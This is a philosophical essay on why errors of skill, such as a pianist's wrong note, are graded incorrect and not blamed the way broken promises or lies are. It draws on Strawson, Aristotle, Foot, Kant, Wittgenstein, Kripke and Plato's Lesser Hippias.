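# Mistake and wrongdoing: why errors of skill are judged incorrect and not blameworthy

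## What counts as a mistake, a wrong and blame

An action can be faulty in more than one way. A pianist at a recital plays an F natural where the score has an F sharp. A friend who promised to pick somebody up from hospital decides to stay in and watch television instead. English uses the word "wrong" for both the note and the choice, but people respond to them differently. Listeners may wince at the F natural, and a teacher may circle the bar, but hardly anyone would think the pianist had treated them badly. The person waiting at the hospital will probably resent the friend, want an apology, and rely less on the friend's next promise.

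The amount of harm does not seem to explain this difference. One wrong note in the last bar can ruin an hour of recording, while breaking a promise to return a book on Tuesday may do its owner no harm. Yet the book's owner has a kind of complaint that the recording engineer lacks.

### The terms

A skill is a learned ability to bring about a certain kind of result reliably and in varied conditions. Someone who can play a passage only at home, on one piano, at one speed, has less of the skill than someone who can play it on whatever piano a concert hall provides. A standard of correctness is what a performance must meet to count as done right in a given activity. For example, an archer's arrow must hit the target, a pianist must play the notes in the score, and a writer must spell words as the dictionary does. A mistake is a performance that unintentionally falls short of such a standard,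 so a pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke has not made a mistake.

A mistake also has to be something the person did. Amaya argues in *Agency and Mistakes* that a mistake has enough rational structure to count as an action but fails a standard of success. The least demanding such standard is that the agent does what they intended. A person can therefore deny having made a mistake either by disputing the standard ("It was too hard for me") or by disputing that the thing was their own doing, as a pianist could if somebody had knocked their elbow.

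A duty is a requirement that binds a person whether or not they care about meeting it. Wrongdoing is the breach of a duty, whether or not the person is to blame. Blame is a response to a person, such as resentment, indignation or a demand for an apology, that goes beyond grading what they did. An excuse is a fact that removes or reduces blame for an act without making the act right.

The distinction between grading and blaming owes much to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Blame* (2014). Smart compared grading people to judging one apple better than the others at the supermarket. A referee who admits in a letter of recommendation that a young philosopher writes poorly is grading the candidate without blaming them. Smart thought that blame adds a judgment that the person is responsible, and many later philosophers have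 thought it requires more than that. The word "blame" also has a purely causal sense, in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour. The F natural is to blame for the ruined recording in that sense, but this doesn't imply that anyone should resent the pianist.

### Falling short, doing wrong, being to blame

"That was wrong" can mean that the act fell short of a standard of correctness, that it breached a duty, or that the person is to blame. Playing the F natural fell short of a standard but breached no duty. An assassin who hits his target exactly as intended meets the standard of marksmanship but does something terrible.

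Wrongdoing and blame are harder to distinguish, because they so often occur together. J. L. Austin's (1956) lecture on excuses contrasts two defences. In a justification, people accept responsibility for what they did but deny that it was bad. In an excuse, they admit that it was bad but don't accept full responsibility, or any. In Austin's example, someone who dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying "An emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "There was a wasp."

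If Austin is right, an act can be wrong while the agent escapes some or all of the blame. R. Jay Wallace has argued instead that an excuse works by showing that the agent broke no obligation. On this view, obligations govern choices directly and bodily movements only through them, so a person who does harm by accident breaks no obligation because they never made the forbidden choice. The view explains why blame should stop when an excuse comes to light, since there was no breach to blame anyone for.

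Sliwa, in *The Power of Excuses*, thinks Wallace's account explains too much. Suppose a villain threatens to kill a child unless the parent compliments his hideous sweater, and the parent lies. The parent chose permissibly, so the parent has a justification and needs no excuse. Suppose instead that a witness gives in to police intimidation and testifies falsely, sending an innocent person to prison. The threats were serious, but less serious than years in prison. The witness acted wrongly, yet the intimidation still matters when others decide how harshly to respond. Wallace's account has no obvious place for this witness. Sliwa also argues that people promise to do things, not just to choose to do them, so a parent who promised only to *choose* to pick up the child from nursery would arouse suspicion.

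Sliwa seems to have the stronger argument, at least for promises. If the friend had set out for the hospital and an accident had closed the road, the person waiting would have no cause for resentment, but the friend would still have failed to do what they promised and would owe at least a phone call.

A separate dispute is whether someone can be properly blamed without having done wrong. A man who sneaks off with an umbrella he believes is a stranger's has stolen nothing if the umbrella is his own, but he hardly seems innocent. *Entre devoir et responsabilité* (2024) discusses the puzzle of an umbrella thief who seems blameworthy without having failed in a duty, and defends the view that there is no blameworthiness without wrong.

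### Blame as a response to someone's will

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture about determinism, gives the most influential account of what blame adds to a grade. Strawson asked whether people would have to give up blaming one another if determinism were true. He began with the commonplace that people care a great deal about the attitudes others show towards them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, he observed, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but I will strongly resent them only if they acted out of contempt.

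Strawson may have been too cautious about the pain. The Harvard Gazette's *Pain is more intense when inflicted on purpose* (2008) describes an experiment by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner in which participants received electric shocks. Those who believed another person was shocking them on purpose rated the shock as more painful than those who received the same shock and thought it was an accident. People also seemed to get used to the accidental shocks but not to the deliberate ones.

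Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar attitudes "reactive attitudes". They respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions, and they rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill. The same demand produces different feelings depending on a person's role. If someone treads on another person's hand out of ill will or indifference, the victim feels resentment, a bystander feels indignation on the victim's behalf, and the one who did it feels guilt if they accept the demand.

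Strawson divided the pleas that soften these attitudes into two groups. Pleas in the first group, such as "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized" and "He was pushed", concern a single act. They leave the agent's standing as a fully responsible person intact and show that he could have caused the injury while having all the goodwill anyone could ask of him. (Strawson also put "It was the only way" in this group, though Austin would have called it a justification.) Pleas in the second group, such as "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic", concern the agent. They suggest that resentment towards him is out of place, either generally or for the time being. Later philosophers call the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption.

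People who exempt someone from blame take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing that person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. He wrote that one can fight with such a person but not quarrel with them. He thought that people can take this attitude towards normal adults for a while, out of curiosity or for relief from the strain of involvement, but that nobody could keep it up towards everyone.

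This fits the two opening examples fairly well. The friend who spent the evening watching television showed how little the other person's wait mattered to them. The recitalist showed no attitude to the audience by playing F natural, so the audience had nothing to resent. Exemptions also work differently for skill and for duty. Youth can exempt a child from resentment, but it does not make a wrong note more correct. A six-year-old who plays F natural for F sharp has played exactly as wrong a note as the recitalist.

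Some philosophers doubt that Strawson's account covers all blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports George Sher's objection that people can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything towards him. Wallace replies that someone who feels nothing is only judging Nero blameworthy. People also often still blame someone who says "I did not mean to". For example, a person can resent a friend who simply forgot. Amaya denies that blame requires ill will.

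### Aristotle's three kinds of harm

People sorted harms by the state of mind behind them long before Strawson. In *Nicomachean Ethics* V.8, Aristotle distinguished three ways one person can injure another. A javelin throw can illustrate all three.

For Aristotle, if a man throws something in an empty field and a stranger leaps out of a ditch into its path, the injury is a mishap (*atychema*), because he did not know he would hit anyone and could not reasonably have expected to. If he throws it across a path that people use, without looking, the injury is a mistake (*hamartema*). He meant no harm and did not know he would hit anyone, but he could have expected it, and the cause of his ignorance lay in himself. If he knowingly throws it at someone, he commits an act of injustice (*adikema*). Doing so in a sudden rage does not make him an unjust man, whereas doing so from choice, after deliberating,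 shows that he is unjust and wicked.

Aristotle also held that an involuntary act can be unjust without being an act of injustice, which is already close to separating wrongdoing from blame.

But Aristotle's scheme sorts harms by knowledge and choice, so it does not draw the contrast between skill and duty. It does not cover the pianist, who injured nobody. If a superb javelin thrower and a hopeless one each injure someone by throwing across the path without looking, they have made the same mistake in Aristotle's sense, however skilled their throws were. "Mistake" here means a harm done in avoidable ignorance, which is much narrower than a performance that falls short of a standard of correctness.

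In *Wrongs and Responsibility in Pre-Roman Law* (2004), the legal historian David Ibbetson argues that Aristotle's division belongs to a tradition that considered how far a person acted voluntarily, while Roman private law measured conduct against an external standard. He adds that the two approaches would almost always give the same result on the same facts. Aristotle came nearer to the contrast between skill and duty in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he briefly remarks that a willing error is preferable to an unwilling one in art but not in virtue.

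### The archer

The standard example of what a judgment of skill covers is an archer's shot, which the contemporary philosopher Ernest Sosa uses to explain knowledge. Sylvan, in *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?*, summarizes the three assessments. A shot is accurate if it hits the bullseye. It is skilled (Sosa's word is "adroit") if it manifests the archer's ability to hit targets. It is "apt" if its accuracy manifests that ability, that is, if it is accurate because it is skilled.

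The third assessment is needed because a shot can be both accurate and skilled even when the skill doesn't explain the accuracy. Suppose an expert shoots an arrow perfectly, a gust blows it off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. The archer shot well and the arrow hit, but it hit because of the second gust rather than the archer's skill.

How good a shot is doesn't settle whether anyone should have fired it. An assassin's shot can be accurate because it is skilled. Conversely, someone who fires at an attacker's head in self-defence and hits the shoulder has made a poor shot, though a fortunate one if the wound stopped the attack. As Sylvan notes, Sosa has stressed many times that being good as a performance is independent of being good all things considered.

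On Sylvan's own view, judgments of skill are narrower still. He imagines a former professional skateboarder, fifteen years out of practice, who bets his friends that he can still do an old trick. The skateboarder will win $50 if he succeeds but must buy everyone a dinner he cannot afford if he fails. The bet is foolish because he has no good reason for his confidence, yet he does the trick flawlessly. Sosa has replied that we can also assess an attempt by how well the performer judged the risk, as we do when a tennis player picks the wrong stroke. Sylvan accepts that such criticism makes sense but denies that it concerns the player's skill in making the stroke.

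Judging a shot is also different from judging an archer. Suppose an expert hits the target 90% of the time and a novice 60%, with each shot independent of the others. If an unseen archer misses, the miss favours "novice" over "expert" by 4 to 1, because the novice misses 40% of the time and the expert 10%. Three misses in a row favour "novice" by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

Even the novice misses three times in a row only about 6 times in 100, so such quick evidence is rare. A more typical run of ten arrows from the novice has six hits and four misses. Each hit favours "expert" by 3 to 2, but the whole run favours "novice" by about 22 to 1. A typical ten from the expert, with nine hits and a miss, favours "expert" by a little under 10 to 1. If earlier evidence had already put the odds at 99 to 1 that the archer was an expert, one miss would only lower them to about 25 to 1.

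A shot that misses is incorrect whoever took it, and we can see that from the target, but we need to see many shots to judge the archer. Broken promises seem to work differently. If a friend breaks a promise to someone at the hospital one evening, that person has a complaint about that evening, and the friend cannot answer it by citing an excellent record of keeping promises. Sliwa likewise says that someone who has betrayed a secret gains nothing by pointing out that they are generally discreet.

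There are at least four possible explanations for the difference between the note and the promise. They are compatible, and any of them may cover only some cases.

- The aim is optional. Nobody has to play the piano, and a person who stops caring about the right notes can walk away from the standard. The friend cannot get out of the promise by ceasing to care about it.
- Skill does not measure the will. A wrong note is evidence of what someone is able to do, and a promise broken by choice is evidence of how they regard other people.
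- A mistake wrongs nobody. The friend owed the lift to a particular person, who can complain of not getting it, while the pianist's F sharp was not owed to anyone in that way.
- Learners need room to err. People acquire a skill by failing at it many times, so blaming each failure would discourage them from learning, whereas nobody has to break a series of promises in order to learn to keep one.

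## The tennis player who does not care and the liar who does not care

If the aim of a skill is optional, someone who doesn't share that aim should be able to answer criticism in a way that a liar cannot. Wittgenstein (1965) compared the two cases in a pair of imaginary conversations in his 1929 talk, *Lecture on Ethics*.

Wittgenstein imagined two conversations. In the first, he is playing tennis, and an onlooker remarks that he plays pretty badly. He answers that he knows, but doesn't want to play any better. Wittgenstein thought the onlooker could only say, "Ah then that's all right." In the second, he has told somebody a preposterous lie, and that person tells him he is behaving like a beast. He again answers that he knows he behaves badly, but doesn't want to behave any better. This time the other person would instead say, "Well, you ought to want to behave better."

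Wittgenstein called the remark about tennis a judgment of relative value. In such a judgment, we measure something against a standard fixed beforehand, and we can restate the result as a fact. "This is the right way to Granchester" means that this is the quickest way there. A good runner runs a certain number of miles in a certain number of minutes. On this account, to call the recitalist's F natural wrong is only to say that the score has an F sharp.

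The remark about the lie is a judgment of absolute value, and Wittgenstein thought that no statement of fact could replace it. He imagined an omniscient person writing a book that recorded every movement of every body and every state of mind. The book would describe a murder in full physical and psychological detail and contain all the relative judgments, but nothing in it would be or imply an ethical judgment. He said that an absolutely right road would have to be one that everybody, on seeing it, would necessarily take or be ashamed of not taking. He thought that nothing in the world has that kind of power over people, and concluded that talk of absolute value is strictly nonsense, though he respected the urge to talk that way. According to *From nonsense to openness* (Backström, 2017), he kept making such remarks for the rest of his life but stopped describing them as nonsense.

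The contrast between the conversations doesn't depend on that conclusion. When the onlooker says "that's all right", he still thinks Wittgenstein plays badly. He has only dropped the suggestion that Wittgenstein should do something about it.

The conversations also differ in who is speaking. The man who complains about the lie is the one who was lied to, while an onlooker loses nothing by bad tennis. Backström mainly criticises the lecture for neglecting the relation to other people. In his example, an adult sees children's play turn into bullying. The adult may be unsure what to do but is not free to ignore the children, and anyone who looks away will feel the need for an excuse ("They're just joking around"). Tennis can involve other people too. If Wittgenstein had played just as badly in a doubles tournament, with a partner who had trained for months, "I don't want to play any better"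 would have sounded much worse.

### Rules for the physician and the poisoner

Immanuel Kant had a theory that would explain why the tennis player is not blamed for not caring. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something a person wants or might want. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, whatever the person wants.

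Rules of skill are hypothetical imperatives. Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* gives the example that someone who wants to bisect a line should take ruler and compasses. Kant compared the rules a physician needs to make a man healthy with the rules a poisoner needs to be sure of killing him, and held that the two sets are of equal worth in so far as each achieves its purpose. The physician and the poisoner may even use the same rule, since both need to know the dose at which a drug becomes lethal, but knowing the dose doesn't settle whether the man ought to live.

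Kant also counted advice about how to be happy as hypothetical. He thought everyone wants to be happy, so the advice applies to everyone, but only because they have that aim. Moral requirements, in his view, apply whatever a person's aims are.

Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) shows how a "should" can depend on what a person wants. Someone tells a traveller that he should take a certain train, believing that he is going home. If he is going somewhere else, the adviser will probably have to take the "should" back. A coach who told Wittgenstein's tennis player to bend his knees would probably have to do the same on learning that the player had no wish to improve.

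The coach could still say that Wittgenstein played badly. A poisoner who gets the dose wrong has also done the job badly, even if he no longer cares about it and everyone else is glad he failed. So the advice that goes with a skill binds only those who want to meet its standard, but a performance can be graded by that standard even if the performer doesn't care, just as a wrong note is still wrong when the musician doesn't mind it.

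### Etiquette and the smoking room

We don't withdraw "you shouldn't have lied" on learning that the lie suited the liar's purposes, as we would withdraw travel advice from someone who didn't want to make the trip. Many philosophers took this as a sign that morality has a special authority over everyone. Foot thought it showed very little, because we also criticize bad manners in people who don't care about etiquette.

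Under the etiquette of Foot's day, people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they thought the rule was nonsense or had never thought about it. Foot also imagined a club secretary telling a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member replies that he is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation in the club. The secretary doesn't withdraw the statement, because the rule is enough to support the "should", whatever the member wants.

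Yet nobody thinks that the rules of a smoking room have the dignity that Kant claimed for the moral law. A person can reasonably ask why he should follow them, and may be right that he has no reason to. So a "should" can apply to people who do not care without giving them a reason to obey. In her earlier article, Foot presented her opponents with a dilemma. Either anyone can create reasons for acting by making up silly rules and stating them with an unconditional "should", or an unconditional "should" does not by itself imply a reason. If it does not, her opponents have to show how the moral "should" is different, and she thought they had only asserted that it is.

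Foot accepted that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to follow it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He isn't irrational either, because an irrational person defeats his own purposes and this man may be achieving his very well. Foot suspected that strict teaching produces the feeling that one simply has to do what morality requires. She compared it to feeling as if one is falling while knowing that one is not moving.

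If Foot is right, Wittgenstein's liar can ask which "ought" is meant when he is told that he ought to want to behave better. If it is the moral one, he can agree, since he has already admitted that he is behaving badly, and add that he still doesn't want to behave better. The speaker may instead mean some further "ought" that belongs to no particular system of rules, but Foot said she had never found anyone who could explain it.

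She didn't expect morality to collapse as a result, because some people care about the suffering of others and want to live openly and in good faith with their neighbours without being commanded to. She pointed out that during the siege of Leningrad, only the loyalty its citizens happened to share stood between them and the Germans, and this did not seem to trouble them. She suggested that moral people might do better to think of themselves as volunteers.

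If Foot was right, neither the tennis player nor the liar need have a reason to improve. But the liar is a villain, and people resent villains. Whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether he has a reason, by his own lights, to act differently, and Foot's argument was about reasons. One could object that it is unfair to blame a man for ignoring something that gave him no reason. But the person he lied to is unlikely to blame him any less on learning that the lie was consistent with everything he wanted.

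Etiquette is a harder case for the idea that an optional aim explains the absence of blame. Unlike tennis advice, its rules apply to people whatever they want, yet breaking them can carry very little blame. A guest who answers a third-person invitation in the first person has committed a gaffe, but hardly anyone would resent it as they would resent a lie.

### Replies to Foot, and her own reply

Foot's article alarmed many readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) reports that critics complained it left morality defenceless against anyone without the right desires. Some also took the comparison with etiquette to mean that morality is just a convention, which she never believed. She still held that facts about human life determine what counts as moral.

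John McDowell answered Foot in 1978. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022), which defends his view, explains that for McDowell moral reasons do not depend on the agent's desires, and that moral requirements "silence" other considerations. On this view, if an honest person could make money by lying, the money is no reason at all to lie, rather than a reason outweighed by the dishonesty. McDowell did not claim that people who fail to see things this way must be irrational, and elsewhere he treated that charge as bluff. His reply therefore describes how things look to an honest person but, like Foot's account, does not show that a liar who doesn't care is irrational.

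*Inescapability and Normativity* (2012) discusses two Kantians, Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who try to explain the authority of ethics by what it takes to be an agent, without supposing that there are strange moral facts. Anyone can give up tennis, but nobody can decide to give up acting, because deciding is something agents do. If acting at all commits a person to certain standards, then nobody can escape those standards. David Enoch has objected that being unable to leave a game does not give a player a reason to care about playing it well. His objection extends Foot's point about the smoking room to a practice that nobody can leave.

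Foot gave the most interesting reply. In the 1950s she had argued that everyone has reason to be virtuous because virtue benefits its possessor, but she had already abandoned that view by the time she wrote her 1972 article. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview recorded in 2002 (Voorhoeve 2009), she called that article "notorious" and explained why she had given it up too. Her friend Warren Quinn had asked why anyone should prize practical rationality if despicable acts could count as rational. Philosophers usually started with a theory of rationality, such as getting as much as possible of what you want, and then tried to show that moral action passes its test. Quinn's question persuaded her that a theory of rationality has to pass the test of morality instead.

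Foot pressed the point on Voorhoeve with the case of a young smoker who doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve was inclined to say that the verdict depends on the smoker's attitudes to the future. Foot asked about a smoker who cares whether he will be well dressed at forty, but not whether he will be healthy. Voorhoeve admitted he was torn. Foot argued that most people would call the smoker silly, even though he is acting on his own desires. It is then hard to explain why ignoring one's own future is a failure of reason while ignoring other people is not. Foot's own 1972 position was vulnerable to this argument because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held even then that self-interest gives people reasons whether or not they care about it.

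On Philippa Foot's late view, set out in *Natural Goodness* (2001), the uncaring liar has a defective will because he fails to recognise a reason. She conceded that "irrational" might not be quite the word for him. The standard for judging a will defective comes from what human beings need to live as human beings do. People need to be able to bind one another by promises, for instance, so promise-breaking is a defect. When Voorhoeve said this sounded like preaching, she agreed that it was.

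The late view seems to improve on the bare contrast between optional and non-optional standards, because it gives a reason why one standard is optional and the other isn't. Human life would go on much as before if nobody could play tennis, but not if nobody could rely on what anyone else said. The view also suggests that a skill stops being optional when someone's life depends on it.

### Whether "incorrect" implies "ought not"

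Philosophers of language have argued for over forty years about whether a standard of correctness, by itself, leaves people free to ignore it. Most of their examples are single words.

Suppose a learner of English has mixed up two colour words. He points to a blue scarf in a shop and asks for "the green one". He has used the word incorrectly, but it is less obvious that he has done anything he ought not to have done.

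Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein started the modern debate. Kripke asked what makes it true that someone who uses the plus sign means addition by it. One answer is that they are disposed to give sums. Kripke objected that a disposition only settles what a person will say, whereas someone who means addition by "+" *should* answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even if they are tired and about to say something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes this as a condition on any theory of meaning: whatever fact gives a word its meaning must imply how the speaker ought to apply the word.

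Paul Boghossian later gave what the entry calls the simple argument. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green. So someone who means green by "green" ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise. The conclusion is harder to accept, since it seems to oblige every speaker to apply "green" to every green thing in existence. Daniel Whiting, a defender of the normative view, first weakened it, so that a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing *only if* it is green. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi replied that this is too weak. It implies that the customer has no obligation to call the blue scarf green, but it doesn't forbid him to do so. He has no obligation to whistle either, and he is allowed to whistle. Whiting then changed "ought" to "may", so that a speaker may apply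 "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. In a later version, quoted in the lecture notes *The Normativity of Meaning*, a speaker ought *pro tanto* not to apply "red" to a thing if and only if it isn't red. *Pro tanto* means that other considerations can outweigh the requirement.

Hattiangadi's more basic objection, which Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss share, is that no such conclusion follows in any version. "Correct" can simply distinguish things that meet a standard from those that don't. A child who is too short for a roller coaster falls below a standard, but there is nothing she ought to have done about it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Oughts and Thoughts*, a review of Hattiangadi's book, illustrates the point with Maria, a speaker who means table by "table". She applies the word correctly to something if and only if it is a table, but this doesn't require her to apply the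 word to anything.

Whiting argues in his defence that calling something "correct" ordinarily does more than classify it. He borrows Gideon Rosen's distinction between being correct and having the feature that makes something correct. When a pianist plays the notes of the Moonlight Sonata, the performance has that feature. To call the performance correct is to add that a performance of that kind requires playing those notes. Whiting argues that calling a use of "green" correct likewise says more than that the thing was green. The encyclopedia entry, which Glüer and Wikforss helped to write, replies that this at most leaves room for a normative notion of correctness and doesn't show that the correctness of words is normative.

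The learner in the shop has misused a word, whereas an English speaker who calls the blue scarf green because the light is yellow has used the word properly to say something false. *Normativity and correctness* (2008) objects that Hattiangadi conflates the two. She takes her opponents to hold that people must speak truthfully to speak meaningfully, but the paper denies that Kripke and the others held this.

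That seems a fair complaint, but the learner's case doesn't obviously help the normative side. He ought to have said "blue" because he wants the blue scarf, which is an ordinary hypothetical imperative. Kripke's wording is also conditional, since he wrote that someone should answer 125 *if* they intend to accord with what they meant before. In a 2023 abstract listed on PhilArchive, Bartosz Kaluziński similarly objects that rules of language do not govern anybody by themselves, because a person has to consent to being part of the practice. Language is much harder to give up than tennis, but that may only be because almost everyone wants to be understood.

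Whether incorrectness implies an "ought" may not matter much for the question of blame. Consider a driver who went through a red light and tells the police that it was green. If Whiting is right, the driver has broken two requirements, one not to deceive the police and another not to apply "green" to a red light. Nobody would resent the second. The lie works only because "green" means green, and the police object to the driver using that meaning to mislead them. So either incorrectness implies no "ought", or it implies one that people can break without giving anyone cause for resentment.

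### The surgeon who stops caring

A surgeon is halfway through removing a gallbladder when she finds she no longer cares about surgery. When her assistant points out that the knot she has just tied around an artery is slipping, she replies that she knows but doesn't want to tie it any better.

If a surgeon ties a bad knot inside a patient and says she doesn't want to tie a better one, nobody could reply "Ah then that's all right." That would be a perfectly good reply if she had been practising the same knot on a foam pad the evening before. The knot is equally bad in both places, because the standard in both is that it should hold. But she now has a duty to the patient, and she cannot carry it out with a knot that slips.

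A surgeon must not let her patient bleed to death. He will bleed if the knot slips, so she must tie one that holds. That the patient will bleed if the knot slips is one of Kant's rules of skill, and a torturer who wanted to keep a victim alive could use it too. The surgeon must follow it because she must not let her patient bleed to death, and losing interest in surgery doesn't release her from that.

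Foot considered a similar case, in which a nurse says that she "has to" make her rounds at a certain time. Foot replied that this is not a categorical requirement, because the nurse has accepted a role and can always revoke her acceptance. That is plausible if the nurse is thinking about next month. The surgeon could have turned down the operation last week and can resign tomorrow, but during the operation she can leave only by handing over to somebody competent. Foot recognised duties of this sort in her later work on euthanasia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought that a person's claim to be kept alive is usually a matter of charity, but becomes a matter of justice when a doctor has a contractual duty to that patient. The law also attaches duties to taking on a task.

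The surgeon's duty to her patient doesn't require her to meet every part of the standard of skill. If she ties a clumsy knot that holds, she wrongs nobody. The duty also doesn't require her to start caring again. If she shrugs, reties a faulty knot properly and finishes the operation bored, the patient has received the stitching he was entitled to. We might still think less of her for not caring, but this is a separate criticism, like telling Wittgenstein's liar that he ought to *want* to behave better.

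So whether a standard of skill is optional depends on the situation of the person using the skill. "Nobody has to play the piano" is not quite true of a recitalist, because people have bought tickets. A pianist who announced at the interval that they no longer cared about the notes, and then played the second half carelessly, would owe the audience an apology and probably a refund.

That leaves a problem for the idea that mistakes escape blame because their aims are optional. Suppose the surgeon cares, concentrates and ties the knot as well as she can, but it slips anyway. Getting it right was not optional for her, or for the recitalist trying to play F sharp for a paying audience. But hardly anyone would respond to either of them as they would to the surgeon who shrugged and left the knot as it was.

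## The expert who makes a mistake on purpose

People respond very differently to a surgeon who shrugs at a slipping knot and one whose knot slips despite her concentration. This may be because the first surgeon's indifference shows what she is willing to let happen, while the second surgeon's slip suggests that she can't tie the knot securely every time.

If skill is about what people can do and duty about what they choose to do, the two should differ most clearly when someone who could have got a thing right gets it wrong on purpose. Philosophers have argued about such people since Plato.

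### The runner who loses on purpose

In Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, Socrates argues about Homer with Hippias, a travelling teacher who says he has never met his superior at anything. Hippias admires Achilles as an honest man and thinks Odysseus is a liar. Socrates answers that Achilles doesn't always keep his word either. Hippias replies that Achilles speaks falsely without meaning to, while Odysseus does it on purpose. Socrates then asks which kind of person is better.

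In the translation of Plato's Lesser Hippias published by Perseus, an online library of classical texts, Socrates begins with a race, where running slowly is running badly. He asks whether the better runner is the one who runs slowly by choice or the one who can't help it, and Hippias picks the first. Hippias gives the same answer about wrestlers who fall and voices that sing out of tune, and he would rather have feet that limp only when he wants them to than feet that limp against his will. He also agrees that an archer who misses on purpose has a better mind for archery than one who misses by accident, and that a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by accident.

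Socrates next turns to the mind, which everyone wants to have in the best possible condition, and asks whether it is better for a mind to do wrong by choice or involuntarily. Hippias protests that it would be terrible if deliberate wrongdoers turned out to be the better people. Socrates then gets him to agree that justice must be a power, or knowledge, or both, so a more capable and knowledgeable mind is more just. Such a mind also does disgraceful things only when it chooses to, just as the good runner runs slowly only when he chooses to. Socrates concludes that the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias says he can't agree, and Socrates replies that he can't agree with himself either.

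Benjamin Jowett, who translated the dialogue in the nineteenth century, was unsure whether its author meant to defend the paradox or refute it. (Plato may not have written it, though Jowett thought he probably did.) The words "if there be such a man" may resolve the paradox. Socrates is known for the view that vice is ignorance, and if nobody does wrong knowingly, there are no deliberate wrongdoers to admire. This answer won't satisfy anyone who believes that some people do wrong knowingly.

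Anybody can run slowly, so losing a race on purpose is not evidence that someone is a good runner or a bad one. Similarly, an archer's accidental miss is some evidence that he is a novice, but a deliberate miss is no evidence either way, because experts and novices can both miss whenever they want to.

### Blamed as an artist or as a man

Aristotle accepted what Hippias said about the runner but refused to extend it to the good man. In art, he wrote, the person who errs willingly is preferable, but in practical wisdom and the virtues "he is the reverse". (Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live, and "art" covers any skill of making or producing something.)

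On this view, Socrates went wrong when he got Hippias to agree that justice is a power or a kind of knowledge. Echeñique (2018), in *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills*, points to a passage in which Aristotle says that knowledge and capacities can serve opposite ends, much as Kant's physician and poisoner can use the same rule. A virtue, by contrast, is a disposition to act well, so an honest person is disposed to tell the truth and not merely able to.

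Aristotle also thought that the products of a skill have their goodness in themselves. A grammatical sentence is no worse if the writer copied it from a teacher or hit on it by luck. But an act counts as *done justly* only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. On Echeñique's reading, the goodness of a sentence doesn't depend on the writer's skill, whereas the goodness of a just act depends at least partly on the agent. So someone who deliberately chooses an unjust act isn't holding back a virtue he possesses, because choosing well is part of that virtue.

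The philosopher Henry Veatch illustrates the contrast between skill and goodness with a cabinet maker in *Why Morals and Ethics Are Not Simply an Art of Living*, a chapter of his book *Rational Man*. The cabinet maker may decide to work badly or not at all and remain perfectly competent, but somebody who knows what he ought to do and decides not to do it is not a good man. Veatch concludes that the relevant difference is between knowing what needs doing and *choosing* to do it. He refers to choosing rather than doing because an airline strike can keep a loyal friend from turning up where he is needed.

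In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas used Aristotle's remark to answer a puzzle about blame. New Advent's *The consequences of human actions by reason of their goodness and malice* is a translation of the relevant part of his *Summa Theologica*. Aquinas used the word "sin" for any action that fails to reach its proper end, so a grammarian who writes badly and a doctor who gives the wrong medicine both sin. The objection he was answering is that nobody blames an artist for making something bad, since an artist can make good or bad things as he pleases, so nobody should blame a bad moral action either.

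Aquinas replied that an artist can fail in two ways. He can miss the particular end he set himself, as when a carpenter tries to build a sound chest but the lid sticks, and people then blame him *as an artist*. He can also depart from the general end of human life, as when a carpenter deliberately uses rotten wood and varnishes over it to deceive the buyer, and people then blame him *as a man*. In moral matters the only end is the general one, so a wrongdoer cannot excuse himself by saying that his fault was only one of technique.

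Blaming someone "as an artist", in this sense, is close to what Smart called grading. Aquinas held that an artist is also at fault, as an artist, if he means to produce something bad but produces something good. By this reasoning, a chess player who takes money to lose but accidentally checkmates her opponent is at fault as a chess player.

### Keeping the result and changing the intention

We can turn Aristotle's remark into a test. We keep the bad result the same, suppose the person intended it, and see whether we then judge the person better or worse.

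A teacher who writes "recieve" on the blackboard because she thinks it is correct is a worse speller than a teacher should be, but writing it to show the class a common error doesn't count against her spelling. Foot used an example of this kind in her essay "Virtues and Vices". According to a summary of the essay, *Virtues and Vices* (monkemanx, 2026), she observed that "I did it deliberately" rebuts the accusation that someone can't spell. A man who has acted unjustly or uncharitably only casts more doubt on his virtue by saying the same thing.

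In the next case, a grandmaster leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. If she overlooked the threat, she has blundered. If a betting syndicate paid her to lose, her chess is as good as we thought, but she has cheated everyone who took the game seriously. When we learn that she did it on purpose for the money, we think better of her as a player but worse of her as a person. If she did it on purpose while playing her six-year-old grandson, we still think better of her as a player, but we needn't think worse of her as a person and may even like her more.

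At a dinner, a man asks a colleague how her husband is. Her husband left her the week before. If the man hadn't heard, the question was unlucky or at worst tactless, but if he had heard and asked because he wanted to see her face, it was cruel. We judge him much more harshly in the second case, even though he turns out to be less socially clumsy than he might have seemed. He knew exactly which question would hurt, and that skill hardly excuses him.

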